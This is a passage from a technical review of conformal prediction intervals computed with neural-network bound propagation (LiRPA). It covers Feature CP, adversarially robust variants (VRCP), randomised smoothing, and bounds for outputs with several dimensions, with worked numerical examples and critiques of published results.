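Bisection can also make the residual negligible. If the search continues until the head's output passes y, the segment between v̂ and the final point must contain an exact surrogate feature, because the head is continuous. Thirty halvings locate it to within about a billionth of the segment's length.

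Stopping the search much too early does more damage, because the search converges more slowly where the head is flat. For example, two points with a residual of 1 and slopes of 0.5 and 2 have exact Euclidean scores of 2.0 and 0.5. After ten steps of size 0.01, their computed scores are 0.10 and 0.28, which reverses their order. Residuals below 1% rule out errors this large, but the residuals have to be checked for each network.

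#### Tuning the number of steps

The proof assumes the number of steps is fixed in advance, but Teng and colleagues tune it on the calibration data. They set aside a fifth of the calibration points, compute scores on the rest with different numbers of steps, and choose a number for which coverage on the held-out fifth is just over the target. The score function then depends on the calibration points but not on the new point, which breaks the symmetry between them, so the ranking argument no longer applies directly.

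The possible loss of coverage is limited. For independent data, if the user chooses among K numbers of steps and calibrates on n scores, the average probability that the new score is at most Q can fall below 1 − α by no more than

√(ln K / (2n))

With ten candidates, this limit is 3.4 percentage points for 1,000 scores and 1.1 points for 10,000. It holds for any rule that picks one of the candidates, and the actual loss is probably smaller. Tuning on training data, or on other points not used for calibration, avoids the problem.

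The number of search steps can be tuned on the share of held-out outputs that fall inside the LiRPA interval. If the search is too short, the ball is small and the interval starts to miss outputs. Band Detection's acceptance rate cannot be used to detect a short search, because the same flawed search produces Q, which keeps the rate at about 90% of true outputs for almost any number of steps. Tuning on the interval's coverage also offsets slack, since looser bounds reach 90% with fewer steps and a smaller Q.

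The number and size of the search steps also differ between datasets. The commands that Teng and colleagues published with their code use 80 steps of size 0.001 for a synthetic dataset with several outputs and 10 steps of size 0.1 for street photographs.

### What the efficiency theorem compares

Teng and colleagues also prove that Feature CP gives shorter intervals than the plain method on average, under assumptions they call the cubic conditions. Using a single quantile for all points gives most of them a larger margin than they need, because their scores are below the 90% quantile. The most important condition requires this excess to be smaller in feature space than in output space, after multiplying the feature-space distances by a constant L that limits how fast the output length can change with the radius.

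To test the condition, Teng and colleagues measured the average distance between the individual scores and their quantile. On crime data from US communities, it was 0.115 in feature space and 0.807 in output space, and the other nine datasets gave similar ratios. But they left out L to simplify the computation, and without it the two distances have different units. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights on them doubles the feature-space distance without changing the network's predictions. On the crime data, the measurements support the condition only if L is below about 7.

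The theorem also compares the plain interval with the exact image of the ball, but the user gets the LiRPA interval. If the exact image is 5% shorter than the plain interval and the LiRPA interval is 10% longer than the exact image, the user's interval is 4.5% longer than the plain one. Teng and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the exact image's length converges to a limit with an error of order 1/n. Even with more calibration data, the relaxation gap on the limiting ball remains.

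### Reported lengths

Teng and colleagues tested Feature CP on ten datasets with one output each. The networks had four linear layers of width 64, two in the feature part and two in the head. Half of the data outside the test set went to training and half to calibration. Each result is an average over five random seeds. Interval lengths are in multiples of the average absolute output in the training data.

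For comparison, the table also includes the plain method applied to a network with random, untrained weights, and conformalized quantile regression (CQR). CQR trains a network to predict a lower and an upper quantile of the output, then uses conformal calibration to adjust both.

| Data | Plain | Feature CP | Plain, untrained network | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1.99 | 1.99 | 4.85 | 1.60 |
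| Facebook comments 1 | 3.17 | 2.08 | 3.42 | 1.15 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 2.72 | 1.97 | 3.51 | 1.25 |
| Medical spending 19 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.02 | 2.41 |
| Medical spending 20 | 4.17 | 3.37 | 4.10 | 2.47 |
| Medical spending 21 | 4.67 | 3.93 | 4.08 | 2.26 |
| Student achievement | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.23 | 0.20 |
| Protein structure | 1.97 | 1.87 | 4.25 | 1.39 |
| Blog comments | 3.32 | 2.81 | 2.41 | 1.47 |
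| Bike sharing | 1.91 | 1.79 | 4.65 | 0.58 |

Feature CP shortened the intervals by 5 to 34% on eight datasets and made no difference on the other two, community crime and student achievement. The largest improvement was on the first Facebook dataset.

Some of the baselines are weak. On the blog data and all three medical datasets, an untrained network gave shorter plain intervals than a trained one. On the blog data, its plain intervals were also shorter than Feature CP's. CQR's intervals were shorter than Feature CP's on every dataset, and they have an explicit formula, so computing them doesn't require LiRPA.

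Teng and colleagues applied Feature CP to untrained networks to find out where the improvement comes from. On the first Facebook dataset, it shortened the untrained network's intervals by 6%, compared with 34% for the trained network. They conclude that the method relies on information that training puts into the features. On the bike data, however, the reduction was larger without training (11%) than with it (6%).

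The reported coverage describes the sets from Band Detection, while the reported length describes those from Band Estimation. On the first Facebook dataset, Band Detection accepted 90.07% of the true outputs, and the LiRPA intervals had an average length of 2.08. Those intervals cover at least 90.07% if the search is exact, in which case calibrating them directly might make them shorter, but they may cover less if the search stops too early. Counting the test outputs that fall inside the LiRPA intervals would measure their coverage with almost no extra work.

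The coverage figures are also within 0.2 percentage points of the plain method's on every dataset. The ranking argument predicts this for any score, so it is weak evidence about how well the search works or how loose the bounds are.

#### Street photographs

The largest reduction was on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a label for every pixel, where Teng and colleagues report an average interval length of 40.15 for the plain method and 1.032 for Feature CP. They turned the labelling task into regression by blurring the labels into values p between 0 and 1 and predicting log(−log p). On this scale, an interval of length 40 centred on 0 covers practically every value of p. An interval of length 1.032 centred on p = 0.5 runs from about 0.31 to 0.66.

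The plain method therefore gives almost no information here, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A likely reason is that it uses one margin for the whole image. If the score is the largest error over all the pixels, a few badly predicted pixels set the margin for the rest. The head in this experiment was the last two convolution layers, which followed a standard 50-layer image network that computed the features.

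### Choosing where to split the network

Moving the split towards the input gives the head more layers. The slope can then vary more between inputs, but LiRPA has more nonlinear layers to relax. Teng and colleagues measured the lengths for three splits of the four-layer network:

| Linear layers in the head | Protein structure | Bike sharing | Blog comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.961 | 1.917 | 3.319 |
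| Two | 1.873 | 1.794 | 2.811 |
| Three | 1.860 | 1.748 | 2.595 |
| Plain method | 1.97 | 1.91 | 3.32 |

The one-layer results match those of the plain method almost exactly, as they should for a linear head. Any reduction in length must come from the nonlinear layers, which are also the only source of relaxation error. The deeper heads gave shorter intervals in these experiments, so any added relaxation error did not cancel the benefit. However, the differences between two and three layers are smaller than the variation between seeds.

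Coverage stayed between 90.0% and 90.3% for protein structure and blog comments and between 89.6% and 89.8% for bike sharing. Teng and colleagues suggest choosing the split by cross-validation. The split is part of the score function, so choosing it, like choosing the number of steps, requires data that calibration doesn't use.

They also varied where they split a large image classifier. The average size of the prediction set was 3.32 with one layer in the head, 3.26 with two and 3.30 with three. For classification, they replaced LiRPA with 1,000 random samples from the feature ball. Samples give an inner approximation, so these results don't measure how LiRPA performs on deeper heads.

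### Feature CQR

Feature CQR applies the same idea to the two quantile predictions of CQR. For each calibration point, it measures how far the features would have to move for the lower prediction to equal the true output, and likewise for the upper prediction. Each distance is positive if that end of the interval has to move outwards to reach the output, and negative if it could move inwards. Teng and colleagues calibrate each end separately and use Band Estimation to convert the two resulting radii into outputs.

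The intervals were 12 to 46% shorter than CQR's on the ten datasets, with measured coverage between 89.9% and 92.2%. For medical spending 20, the length fell from 2.47 to 1.34.

The guarantee is weaker than these measurements suggest because the algorithm uses the 1 − α quantile for each end of the interval. With α = 0.1, the true value can fall beyond each end up to 10% of the time, so the ranking argument guarantees only 80% coverage overall. Using the 1 − α/2 quantile for each end would restore the guarantee to 90%.

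A sound bound can also exclude outputs that belong in the prediction interval when an end of the interval moves inwards. Suppose the lower quantile's head maps its ball to exactly [3.0, 3.4], and LiRPA returns [2.8, 3.6]. The calibrated lower end should be 3.4, but the algorithm uses 3.6 and excludes the outputs between them. A safe method would need an inner approximation of the ball's image in this case. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that Band Estimation only approximates the interval in Feature CQR, and rely on the measured coverage instead.

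They also divided the test points into three groups by output value and recorded the lowest coverage in any group. On the blog data, this minimum rose from 49.1% with CQR to 59.4% with Feature CQR, but on the second Facebook dataset it fell from 70.8% to 65.7%. By their count, Feature CQR was better on four datasets, comparable on five and worse on one. They left Feature CP out of this test because the plain method already has poor coverage within groups, so they did not test whether Feature CP's varying interval lengths give hard inputs the extra width they need.

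### A later re-measurement

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference With Fast Feature Conformal Prediction*, ran Feature CP again as a baseline for a faster approximation based on the head's gradient. Two of the four authors had also worked on the original method. The networks again had four layers of width 64, but the results were much less regular:

| Data | Plain | Feature CP |
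|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1.974 ± 0.071 | 1.939 ± 1.408 |
| Facebook comments 1 | 2.004 ± 0.191 | 2.010 ± 0.182 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 2.016 ± 0.218 | 1.371 ± 0.370 |
| Medical spending 19 | 3.982 ± 0.614 | 3.493 ± 2.734 |
| Medical spending 20 | 4.184 ± 0.316 | 2.730 ± 0.962 |
| Medical spending 21 | 3.732 ± 0.555 | 3.393 ± 1.313 |
| Student achievement | 0.208 ± 0.004 | 0.174 ± 0.038 |
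| Protein structure | 1.661 ± 0.019 | 1.412 ± 0.265 |
| Blog comments | 3.524 ± 0.850 | 2.795 ± 1.385 |
| Bike sharing | 0.703 ± 0.016 | 2.147 ± 0.249 |

Feature CP still had the shorter average interval on eight datasets, but the 34% reduction on the first Facebook dataset disappeared. On the bike data, its intervals were three times as long as the plain ones. The plain intervals there were 63% shorter than in the original experiments, where their average length was 1.91, evidently because the new networks predicted bike use much better. Feature CP's intervals became 20% longer.

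The other problem is that interval lengths vary widely between runs. For medical spending 19, the spread is 2.734 around an average length of 3.493, compared with a spread of 0.35 in the original experiments. Since lengths can't be negative, at least one run must have had an average length of about 5 or more, compared with 3.982 for the plain method. A user who trains only one network may therefore get a result far from the average.

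Results on a synthetic dataset from the same experiments give reason to check the reported coverage. The outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The plain method's intervals had an average length of 0.176 and Feature CP's 0.081, and both methods reportedly covered about 90%. Intervals with 90% coverage must have an average length of at least 3.29 standard deviations of the noise. For Feature CP's intervals to be that long, the plain ones would have to average at least 7.1 standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, this would require the variance of the network's own error to be almost four times that of the noise. Either the network fitted simple linear data poorly, or Feature CP's output intervals covered less than 90%.

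### How much of the length comes from LiRPA

Tang and colleagues note that the configuration of LiRPA may influence the estimated interval and harm Feature CP's performance. The two-layer head has only one hidden layer, so errors cannot compound, but the bounds can still be quite loose if the ball is large.

For a rough estimate, take a head with 64 features and 64 hidden ReLUs, with random weights from the common initialisation described earlier. Let the ball have radius r in the maximum norm, and suppose every ReLU's input range is centred on zero. The typical lengths are:

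| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| IBP | about 82r |
| Linear bounds with parallel lines | about 53r |
| Difference between the outputs at two opposite corners | about 13r |

The exact image is at least as long as the last figure, so in this case the interval from the linear bounds is at most about four times as long as the exact image. The true factor is probably smaller, because other points in the ball may give more extreme outputs. For the same network and ball, the IBP interval is about 50% longer than the one from the linear bounds.

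LiRPA alone could therefore account for the threefold length on the bike data, but other evidence suggests that it was not the only cause. Tang and colleagues' gradient-based approximation uses no relaxation, yet its average length there was 1.138 with the gradient taken at the second layer, which is still 62% longer than the plain interval. This suggests the same problem as in the second version of the five-building example, where the head is steep for inputs that it predicts well. If Feature CP used the same split, LiRPA slack, the head's curvature and errors in the search would together account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

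The causes can be separated on a head this small. With parallel lower lines, the gap at each end is at most the sum over the unstable neurons given earlier. Branch and bound can often find the exact image of the ball under such a head. If that image is also much longer than the plain interval, better bounds won't solve the problem, and it is worth trying another split or score.

Slack also matters less if the calibration takes it into account. The user can define the score as the smallest radius at which the LiRPA interval contains the true output, instead of searching for a surrogate feature. Bisection finds this radius with a few dozen bound computations per calibration point. The intervals have to be nested, so that increasing the radius never removes an output from the interval. If the chosen bounds don't ensure this, the user can fix a grid of radii and extend each interval to include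 the intervals at all smaller radii on the grid.

The ranking argument then applies directly to the interval that the user receives. There is no search residual or step count to tune, and the reported coverage and length refer to the same set. If LiRPA makes every interval 50% too long on either side of the prediction, calibration chooses a smaller radius and the final length is unaffected. Slack affects the final length only when it differs between inputs, because some inputs then get longer intervals than the exact images would give them.

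## Intervals that hold when the input is perturbed

When the ball surrounds a test input that someone may have tampered with, LiRPA has to bound the whole network, not just the prediction head.

### Why coverage falls

The ranking argument fails when an attacker changes only the test inputs, because this can raise their scores while the threshold q still comes from clean data. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) expresses coverage under attack as the probability that an attacked score is at most q. Calibration makes this probability about 90% for clean scores, but it can be arbitrarily lower for attacked ones.

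Suppose the residuals follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so that q is 1.645 standard deviations. If an attacker can move every prediction half a standard deviation away from the true value, the interval contains that value only when the clean residual is at most 1.145 standard deviations, which happens 75% of the time. A shift of one standard deviation lowers coverage to 48%. The intervals stay the same length, so the user can't tell from their length that coverage has fallen.

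Jeary and colleagues restore the guarantee with Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction (VRCP), which has two variants. Both assume that the calibration data are clean and that the attacker moves the test input by at most a user-chosen ε. For regression, both start from conformalized quantile regression (CQR).

### Conformalized quantile regression

For 90% coverage, the two quantiles that the CQR network predicts are usually the 5% quantile, f_lo(x), and the 95% quantile, f_hi(x). The training loss for the quantile at level τ is the pinball loss:

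- τ(y − ŷ) if the true output y is above the prediction ŷ
- (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.05 for a prediction one unit too high. The average loss is therefore lowest at a value that the output exceeds only 5% of the time. The distance between the two quantiles can vary with the input, which *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (2025) describes as useful for data whose noise level varies.

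The trained quantiles have no coverage guarantee of their own, so CQR calibrates them with this score:

s(x, y) = max{ f_lo(x) − y, y − f_hi(x) }

The score is the distance from y to the nearer of the two quantiles, with a minus sign if y lies between them. The outputs with a score of at most q form the interval from f_lo(x) − q to f_hi(x) + q. When the network's quantiles are too far apart, q is negative and the interval gets shorter. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) replaces negative scores with 0, so its calibration can lengthen intervals but never shorten them.

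### The two variants of VRCP

VRCP-I (robust inference) calibrates on clean scores as usual and widens each interval at test time. A verifier such as LiRPA bounds the quantiles over the ball of radius ε around the observed input, and the interval is

[lower bound of f_lo − q, upper bound of f_hi + q]

VRCP-C (robust calibration) uses the verifier on the calibration data instead. For each calibration point, it computes an upper bound on the score that an attacker could cause:

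s⊤(x, y) = max{ upper bound of f_lo − y, y − lower bound of f_hi }

The usual rank rule then gives a threshold q⊤ at least as large as q. For a new input, VRCP-C returns the ordinary CQR interval with q⊤ in place of q, so it does not need to compute bounds at test time.

Four calibration buildings and a target of 80% are enough to show both calculations. The rank is ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the threshold is the largest score. The brackets contain certified bounds over the ball:

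| Building | Low quantile | High quantile | True output | Clean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 [3.8, 4.2] | 6.0 [5.8, 6.2] | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| B | 7.0 [6.8, 7.1] | 9.0 [8.9, 9.2] | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 5.0 [4.6, 5.6] | 8.0 [7.5, 8.4] | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 6.0 [5.8, 6.2] | 7.5 [7.2, 7.7] | 6.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Building B sets q = 0.4. Building C sets q⊤ = 0.8, because an attacker can move its low quantile much further. Suppose the observed input of a new building gives quantiles of 5.5 [5.2, 5.9] and 8.5 [8.1, 8.9]:

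| Method | Calculation | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CQR | 5.5 − 0.4 to 8.5 + 0.4 | [5.1, 8.9] | 3.8 |
| VRCP-I | 5.2 − 0.4 to 8.9 + 0.4 | [4.8, 9.3] | 4.5 |
| VRCP-C | 5.5 − 0.8 to 8.5 + 0.8 | [4.7, 9.3] | 4.6 |

The lengths are similar here, but only VRCP-I adapts to how sensitive the network is at the new input. If the quantiles could move by only 0.05 in either direction, VRCP-I's interval would be 3.9 long and VRCP-C's would still be 4.6.

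### Why both variants keep their coverage

Let x be the clean test input, x̃ the observed one and y the true output. For VRCP-I, the argument compares two intervals:

1. The clean point is exchangeable with the calibration points. With probability at least 1 − α, y therefore lies between f_lo(x) − q and f_hi(x) + q.
2. Since x lies in the ball around x̃, the certified lower bound of f_lo is at most f_lo(x), and the certified upper bound of f_hi is at least f_hi(x).
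3. The VRCP-I interval therefore contains the whole plain interval for the clean input, including y whenever y is in it.

For VRCP-C, let s*(x, y) be the exact largest score over the ball around x, and let q* be the threshold that these exact scores would give:

1. The exact worst-case scores of the calibration points and the clean test point are exchangeable, so s*(x, y) ≤ q* with probability at least 1 − α.
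2. A sound bound is never below the exact score, so q* ≤ q⊤.
3. Since x̃ lies in the ball around x, s(x̃, y) ≤ s*(x, y). The observed score is then at most q⊤, and y is in the interval.

Both arguments hold for every x̃ within the allowed distance, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the network, the calibration data and the true output.

VRCP-I uses a ball around the observed input, and VRCP-C uses balls around clean inputs. The distinction matters if the attacker can move inputs in only one direction. If a building's owner can only understate its floor area, the region for VRCP-I must cover areas above the reported one, while the regions for VRCP-C must cover areas below the true one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, call the region around the observed input the inverted ball.

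### Where loose bounds add length

In VRCP-I, the relaxation gap at each end adds directly to the interval's length. Calibration cannot offset this with a smaller threshold q, because q is computed from clean scores without any bounds.

In VRCP-C, the gap raises the calibration scores and hence q⊤. This lengthens every interval by twice the increase in q⊤, even for inputs where the network is easy to bound. The proof requires only that each calibration bound be sound, so a user can use more computation on some points than on others. With 2,000 calibration scores and a 90% target, q⊤ is the 1,801st smallest score. Tightening any of the 1,800 scores below it has no effect, so branch and bound can start with the other 200.

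Even with exact bounds, the protection would make intervals longer, whether or not anyone had tampered with the input. Jeary and colleagues prove that both variants always return an interval that contains the plain one for the same observed input.

### Computing cost and the choice of ε

VRCP-C computes bounds once, for the calibration set, whereas VRCP-I computes them for each new input. In Jeary and colleagues' image experiments, α-CROWN took about 7.2 seconds per image on a network for 100 classes. Bounding all 4,500 calibration images would therefore take about nine hours, after which VRCP-C predicts as fast as plain conformal prediction. VRCP-I skips this step but adds about 7.2 seconds to each prediction. For a small regression network, CROWN is usually fast enough for either variant.

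VRCP-I also lets the user change ε for each test input without recalibrating. This works because whenever the plain interval for the clean input contains y, the VRCP-I intervals for all values of ε also contain y, each under perturbations of size up to its ε. A user could therefore report intervals for several values of ε and let the reader decide how much tampering is plausible.

VRCP-C needs a new threshold q⊤ for each ε. Computing several thresholds in advance is easy, but the user should not choose between them after seeing the test input. The inputs that lead to a particular choice may be unusual, and the ranking argument does not guarantee 90% coverage among them.

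If the true perturbation is larger than ε, neither variant has a guarantee. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks of unknown strength. They attack the calibration inputs and calibrate on the resulting scores, which requires no certified bounds. Their theory predicts that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack. It stays within a chosen band, such as 87% to 93%, over a range of test-time strengths. A stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without widening it.

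The theory covers classifiers and small perturbations, and the experiments use a single-step attack. Calibrating on attacked data protects only against attacks that raise the scores no more than the calibration attack did. VRCP-C replaces the attacked score with an upper bound on every possible attacked score, so its guarantee does not depend on the attacker's method.

### Results on three regression tasks

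Jeary and colleagues tested both variants on simulated worlds in which several agents move around a plane with fixed landmarks. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents together try to cover three landmarks. In Push, one agent tries to keep another away from a landmark.

For each task, they generated 5,000 starting positions and simulated 25 runs of five steps from each. The network receives the starting position and predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward. The data consisted of 1,000 training points, 2,000 calibration points and 2,000 test points. The networks had three layers, CROWN supplied the bounds, and ε was a distance in the maximum norm. The figures are averages over 50 splits of the data, with a coverage target of 0.9:

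| Task | Method | Coverage, ε = 0.01 | Length | Coverage, ε = 0.02 | Length | Coverage, ε = 0.04 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Plain | 0.871 | 0.480 | 0.834 | 0.484 | 0.745 | 0.490 |
| | VRCP-I | 0.928 | 0.605 | 0.951 | 0.673 | 0.985 | 0.855 |
| | VRCP-C | 0.910 | 0.534 | 0.923 | 0.606 | 0.966 | 0.806 |
| Spread | Plain | 0.864 | 0.595 | 0.834 | 0.602 | 0.768 | 0.612 |
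| | VRCP-I | 0.929 | 0.690 | 0.958 | 0.769 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| | VRCP-C | 0.908 | 0.663 | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.977 | 1.054 |
| Push | Plain | 0.891 | 0.643 | 0.875 | 0.646 | 0.841 | 0.652 |
| | VRCP-I | 0.917 | 0.687 | 0.934 | 0.721 | 0.961 | 0.800 |
| | VRCP-C | 0.905 | 0.674 | 0.910 | 0.711 | 0.924 | 0.795 |

The plain intervals' coverage fell below 0.9 in every case. In Adversary at ε = 0.04, they missed 25.5% of the true outputs instead of 10%. VRCP-I and VRCP-C kept coverage above 0.9 in every case, but in Adversary at ε = 0.04, VRCP-I's intervals were 74% longer than the plain ones and VRCP-C's were 64% longer.

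VRCP-C had shorter intervals than VRCP-I in every comparison but one of the nine. On Spread at ε = 0.04, VRCP-I's intervals were shorter and more likely to contain the true output. This is probably because the Spread network is much more sensitive at some inputs than at others, so VRCP-C has to give every input the margin that the sensitive ones need.

### Loose bounds or a weak attack

Coverage of 0.966 or 0.985 is well above the target. Some of this surplus comes from loose bounds. The rest may come from the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of a loss once and moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This finds the worst input in the ball when the function is linear, but the gradient of a ReLU network can change along the way, so a single step may end far from the worst input.

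Apart from sampling variation, VRCP-C's coverage exceeds 90% only because the bounds are loose and the attack is imperfect. With exact bounds and a perfect attack, the attacked test score would be exchangeable with the calibration scores, and coverage would be almost exactly 90%.

VRCP-I has a third source of surplus. Its ball is centred on the observed input, which may already be ε away from the clean input, so it protects against inputs up to 2ε from the clean one. On a linear network the perfect attack offsets this exactly, but on other networks some surplus can remain.

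For VRCP-C, the true worst-case coverage lies between two measurable numbers. The lower bound is the share of clean test points whose certified worst-case score is at most q⊤. By the ranking argument, this share is about 90% if the user computes these scores in the same way as the calibration scores. The upper bound is the coverage measured under an attack. The worst-case coverage is therefore between about 90% and 96.6% in Adversary at ε = 0.04, and between about 90% and 92.4% in Push. Because the range in Push is narrow, the certified bounds there can be only slightly loose and the attack only slightly weaker than the worst case.

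A stronger attack would narrow the range by lowering its upper end. It could take many small gradient steps from several random starting points, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It should also maximise the CQR score rather than the pinball loss, because maximising the pinball loss would push the two quantiles apart when the true output lies between them, which only makes the interval longer.

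If the stronger attack lowered coverage in Adversary from 96.6% to 91%, most of the surplus would be due to FGSM being a weak attack, and tighter bounds would barely shorten the intervals. If coverage stayed at 96%, loose bounds would be the more likely cause. Branch and bound on the test points, with q⊤ unchanged, could confirm this by raising the lower number. Recalibrating with the tighter bounds would then give shorter intervals.

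The image experiments suggest that the bounds are loose, at least for image networks. Jeary and colleagues used an attack with 100 gradient steps on a ten-class dataset, and VRCP-C still covered 99.5% of the labels, while the plain method covered 87.8%. VRCP-C's sets contained 5.0 classes on average, compared with 1.7 for the plain method.

In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to derive lower and upper limits on the coverage of plain conformal sets under any attack. For the lower limit, they count the points in a separate evaluation set whose worst-case score is still at most q. Reusing the calibration data would repeat an overfitting error that they found in two earlier papers. With a correction for the size of the evaluation set, the limits hold with high probability for all values of ε at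 once.

Their experiments concern image classification, but the same count works with CQR scores. In Adversary at ε = 0.04, the measured 74.5% is only an upper estimate of the plain intervals' worst-case coverage, and the certified count would give a lower limit.

### Larger networks

Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP only on small and medium-sized networks. They expect that for large networks, complete verifiers would be too slow and incomplete verifiers would give bounds too loose to be useful. However, VRCP works with any sound verifier, so it benefits from better ones such as α,β-CROWN.

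Training on attacked inputs would also tighten the bounds, but Jeary and colleagues left it out because they assumed ε is unknown at training time. Massena and colleagues instead build networks with a known limit on how fast the output can change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids verification by averaging a network's output over random noise added to the input. This average changes slowly with the input, regardless of the network's internal structure, so the bounds can be computed without access to the weights and do not loosen with depth.

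The first robust conformal methods smoothed classification scores between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise. After a suitable transformation, a score smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ changes by at most ε/σ when the input moves by ε in the Euclidean norm. Adding ε/σ to the threshold therefore preserves the prediction set's coverage guarantee under perturbations of that size. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) extends this approach with RSCP+, which also accounts for the error in estimating the smoothed score from a finite number of samples. In Jeary and colleagues' image experiments, RSCP+ used 1,024 samples per score and still returned every class for every image.

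#### Bounds for a smoothed regressor

Regression scores have no upper limit, so this transformation does not apply to them directly. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound the output of a smoothed regressor instead. Let g(x) be the average of f(x + e) over the noise e, and let C be the variance of f(x + e). If the input moves by at most R in the Euclidean norm, then g changes by at most

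√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

Knowing the length G of the gradient of g at x gives a tighter limit:

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

For example, with σ = 0.1, R = 0.04, C = 0.25 and G = 1, the first formula limits the change to 0.21 and the second limits it to 0.10. Both limits grow quickly once R exceeds σ. At R = 2σ, the first limit is more than seven times the standard deviation of f under the noise.

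Earlier smoothing methods for regression, such as α-smoothing, estimate how often the noisy outputs fall within an acceptable region. Zhang and Frank object that this discards information about the local shape of the function. They also point out that the earlier certificates are centred on the original network's output, although the user deploys the smoothed network. Using the gradient gave significantly tighter certificates than α-smoothing when the task was to predict the rotation angle of handwritten digits.

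The bounds from their method could replace LiRPA's in VRCP-I, although the method does not produce conformal intervals itself. The user would smooth both quantile predictors, calibrate with the smoothed versions, and widen each end of the interval by the limit above. In practice, the averages, C and G are estimated from samples, so the bounds hold only with high probability. Their failure probability adds to the conformal error rate, as it does for PT-LiRPA.

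The required radius also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. A Euclidean ball of radius R contains a maximum-norm ball of radius ε in d dimensions only if R is at least ε√d. With 25 inputs, protection against changes of up to 0.04 in each coordinate therefore requires R to be at least 0.2.

#### One noisy prediction

Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, RCP1, certifies the coverage probability instead of the score, so it applies to regression without modification. With CQR it works as follows:

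1. Add one random draw of Gaussian noise to each calibration input and compute the scores.
2. Take a quantile of these scores at a level above 90%.
3. Add one draw of noise to the test input and return the CQR interval for the noisy input.

The noisy scores are exchangeable if nobody tampers with the test input. Whether the interval contains y is a yes-or-no outcome, and a perturbation of size r can lower the probability of "yes" from β to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Calibrating at the level Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) therefore restores 90% coverage. The rule for the minimum number of calibration scores then gives:

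| r/σ | Calibration level | Minimum number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

RCP1 needs only one evaluation of the network per input. On image classification, its sets were about as large as those that BinCP, a smoothing method from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), produced with 64 to 128 evaluations. However, RCP1's guarantee holds only on average over the noise as well as the data. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage, and two runs on the same input can return quite different sets.

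Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than VRCP at small radii on the ten-class images. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because they ran RCP1 on a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy but took VRCP's results from its original paper, which used a network with 76.5% accuracy. Their experiments are on images, so how RCP1's intervals compare with VRCP's in regression remains open.

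### When some changes are larger than ε

A limit on the size of every perturbation is a strong assumption, because a few sensors may fail completely while the rest drift slightly. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) instead allows most of the data to move by at most ε and a fraction ρ to change arbitrarily. The shift may affect the outputs as well as the inputs.

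The problem reduces to a shift in the one-dimensional distribution of scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) summarises the result as two increases in the threshold. The first comes from raising the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ, and the second is the largest change in score that a small perturbation can cause. The second increase is the same for all inputs, so it has to cover the most sensitive ones, whereas VRCP-I needs only a bound near the observed input.

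Users can also combine the higher quantile level with VRCP. Suppose at most 3% of test cases change arbitrarily and the rest change by at most ε. If the user calibrates VRCP at 93%, conformal error causes the interval to miss the true output at most 7% of the time, and the arbitrary changes add at most 3%, so coverage is at least 90% even if an attacker chooses which cases to change.

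## Outputs with many dimensions and surrogate models with interval inputs

When a network predicts several numbers, the simplest outer approximation is one interval per output. Together they form a box, which is sound but can be mostly empty because it doesn't capture how the outputs vary together.

### Boxes and extra directions

Suppose a head predicts a building's electricity use this year (y₁) and next year (y₂) from two features, each between −1 and 1:

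r = ReLU(v₁)
y₁ = 5 + 4r + 0.25v₂
y₂ = 5 + 4r − 0.25v₂

Each output ranges from 4.75 to 9.25, so the box has an area of 20.25. But the two outputs never differ by more than 0.5, and the exact image is a thin strip along the diagonal with an area of 4. The head cannot produce the points in the other four fifths of the box. This gets worse with more outputs. Even a ball, which fills 79% of its box in two dimensions, fills only 0.25% of it in ten.

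LiRPA can do better because the backward pass can start from any linear combination of the outputs. For the difference, it starts from

y₁ − y₂ = 0.5v₂

The ReLU cancels before the method has to relax it, so the range [−0.5, 0.5] is exact. Subtracting one interval of the box from the other would give [−4.5, 4.5]. For the sum, 10 + 8r, the chord gives an upper bound of 18, and a lower line with slope 0 gives a lower bound of 10. (CROWN's area rule would choose slope 1 here and return 2.) The result is four inequalities:

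10 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 18
−0.5 ≤ y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5

These bounds enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides, which in this case is the exact image. Someone budgeting for both years can also use the bounds on the sum directly.

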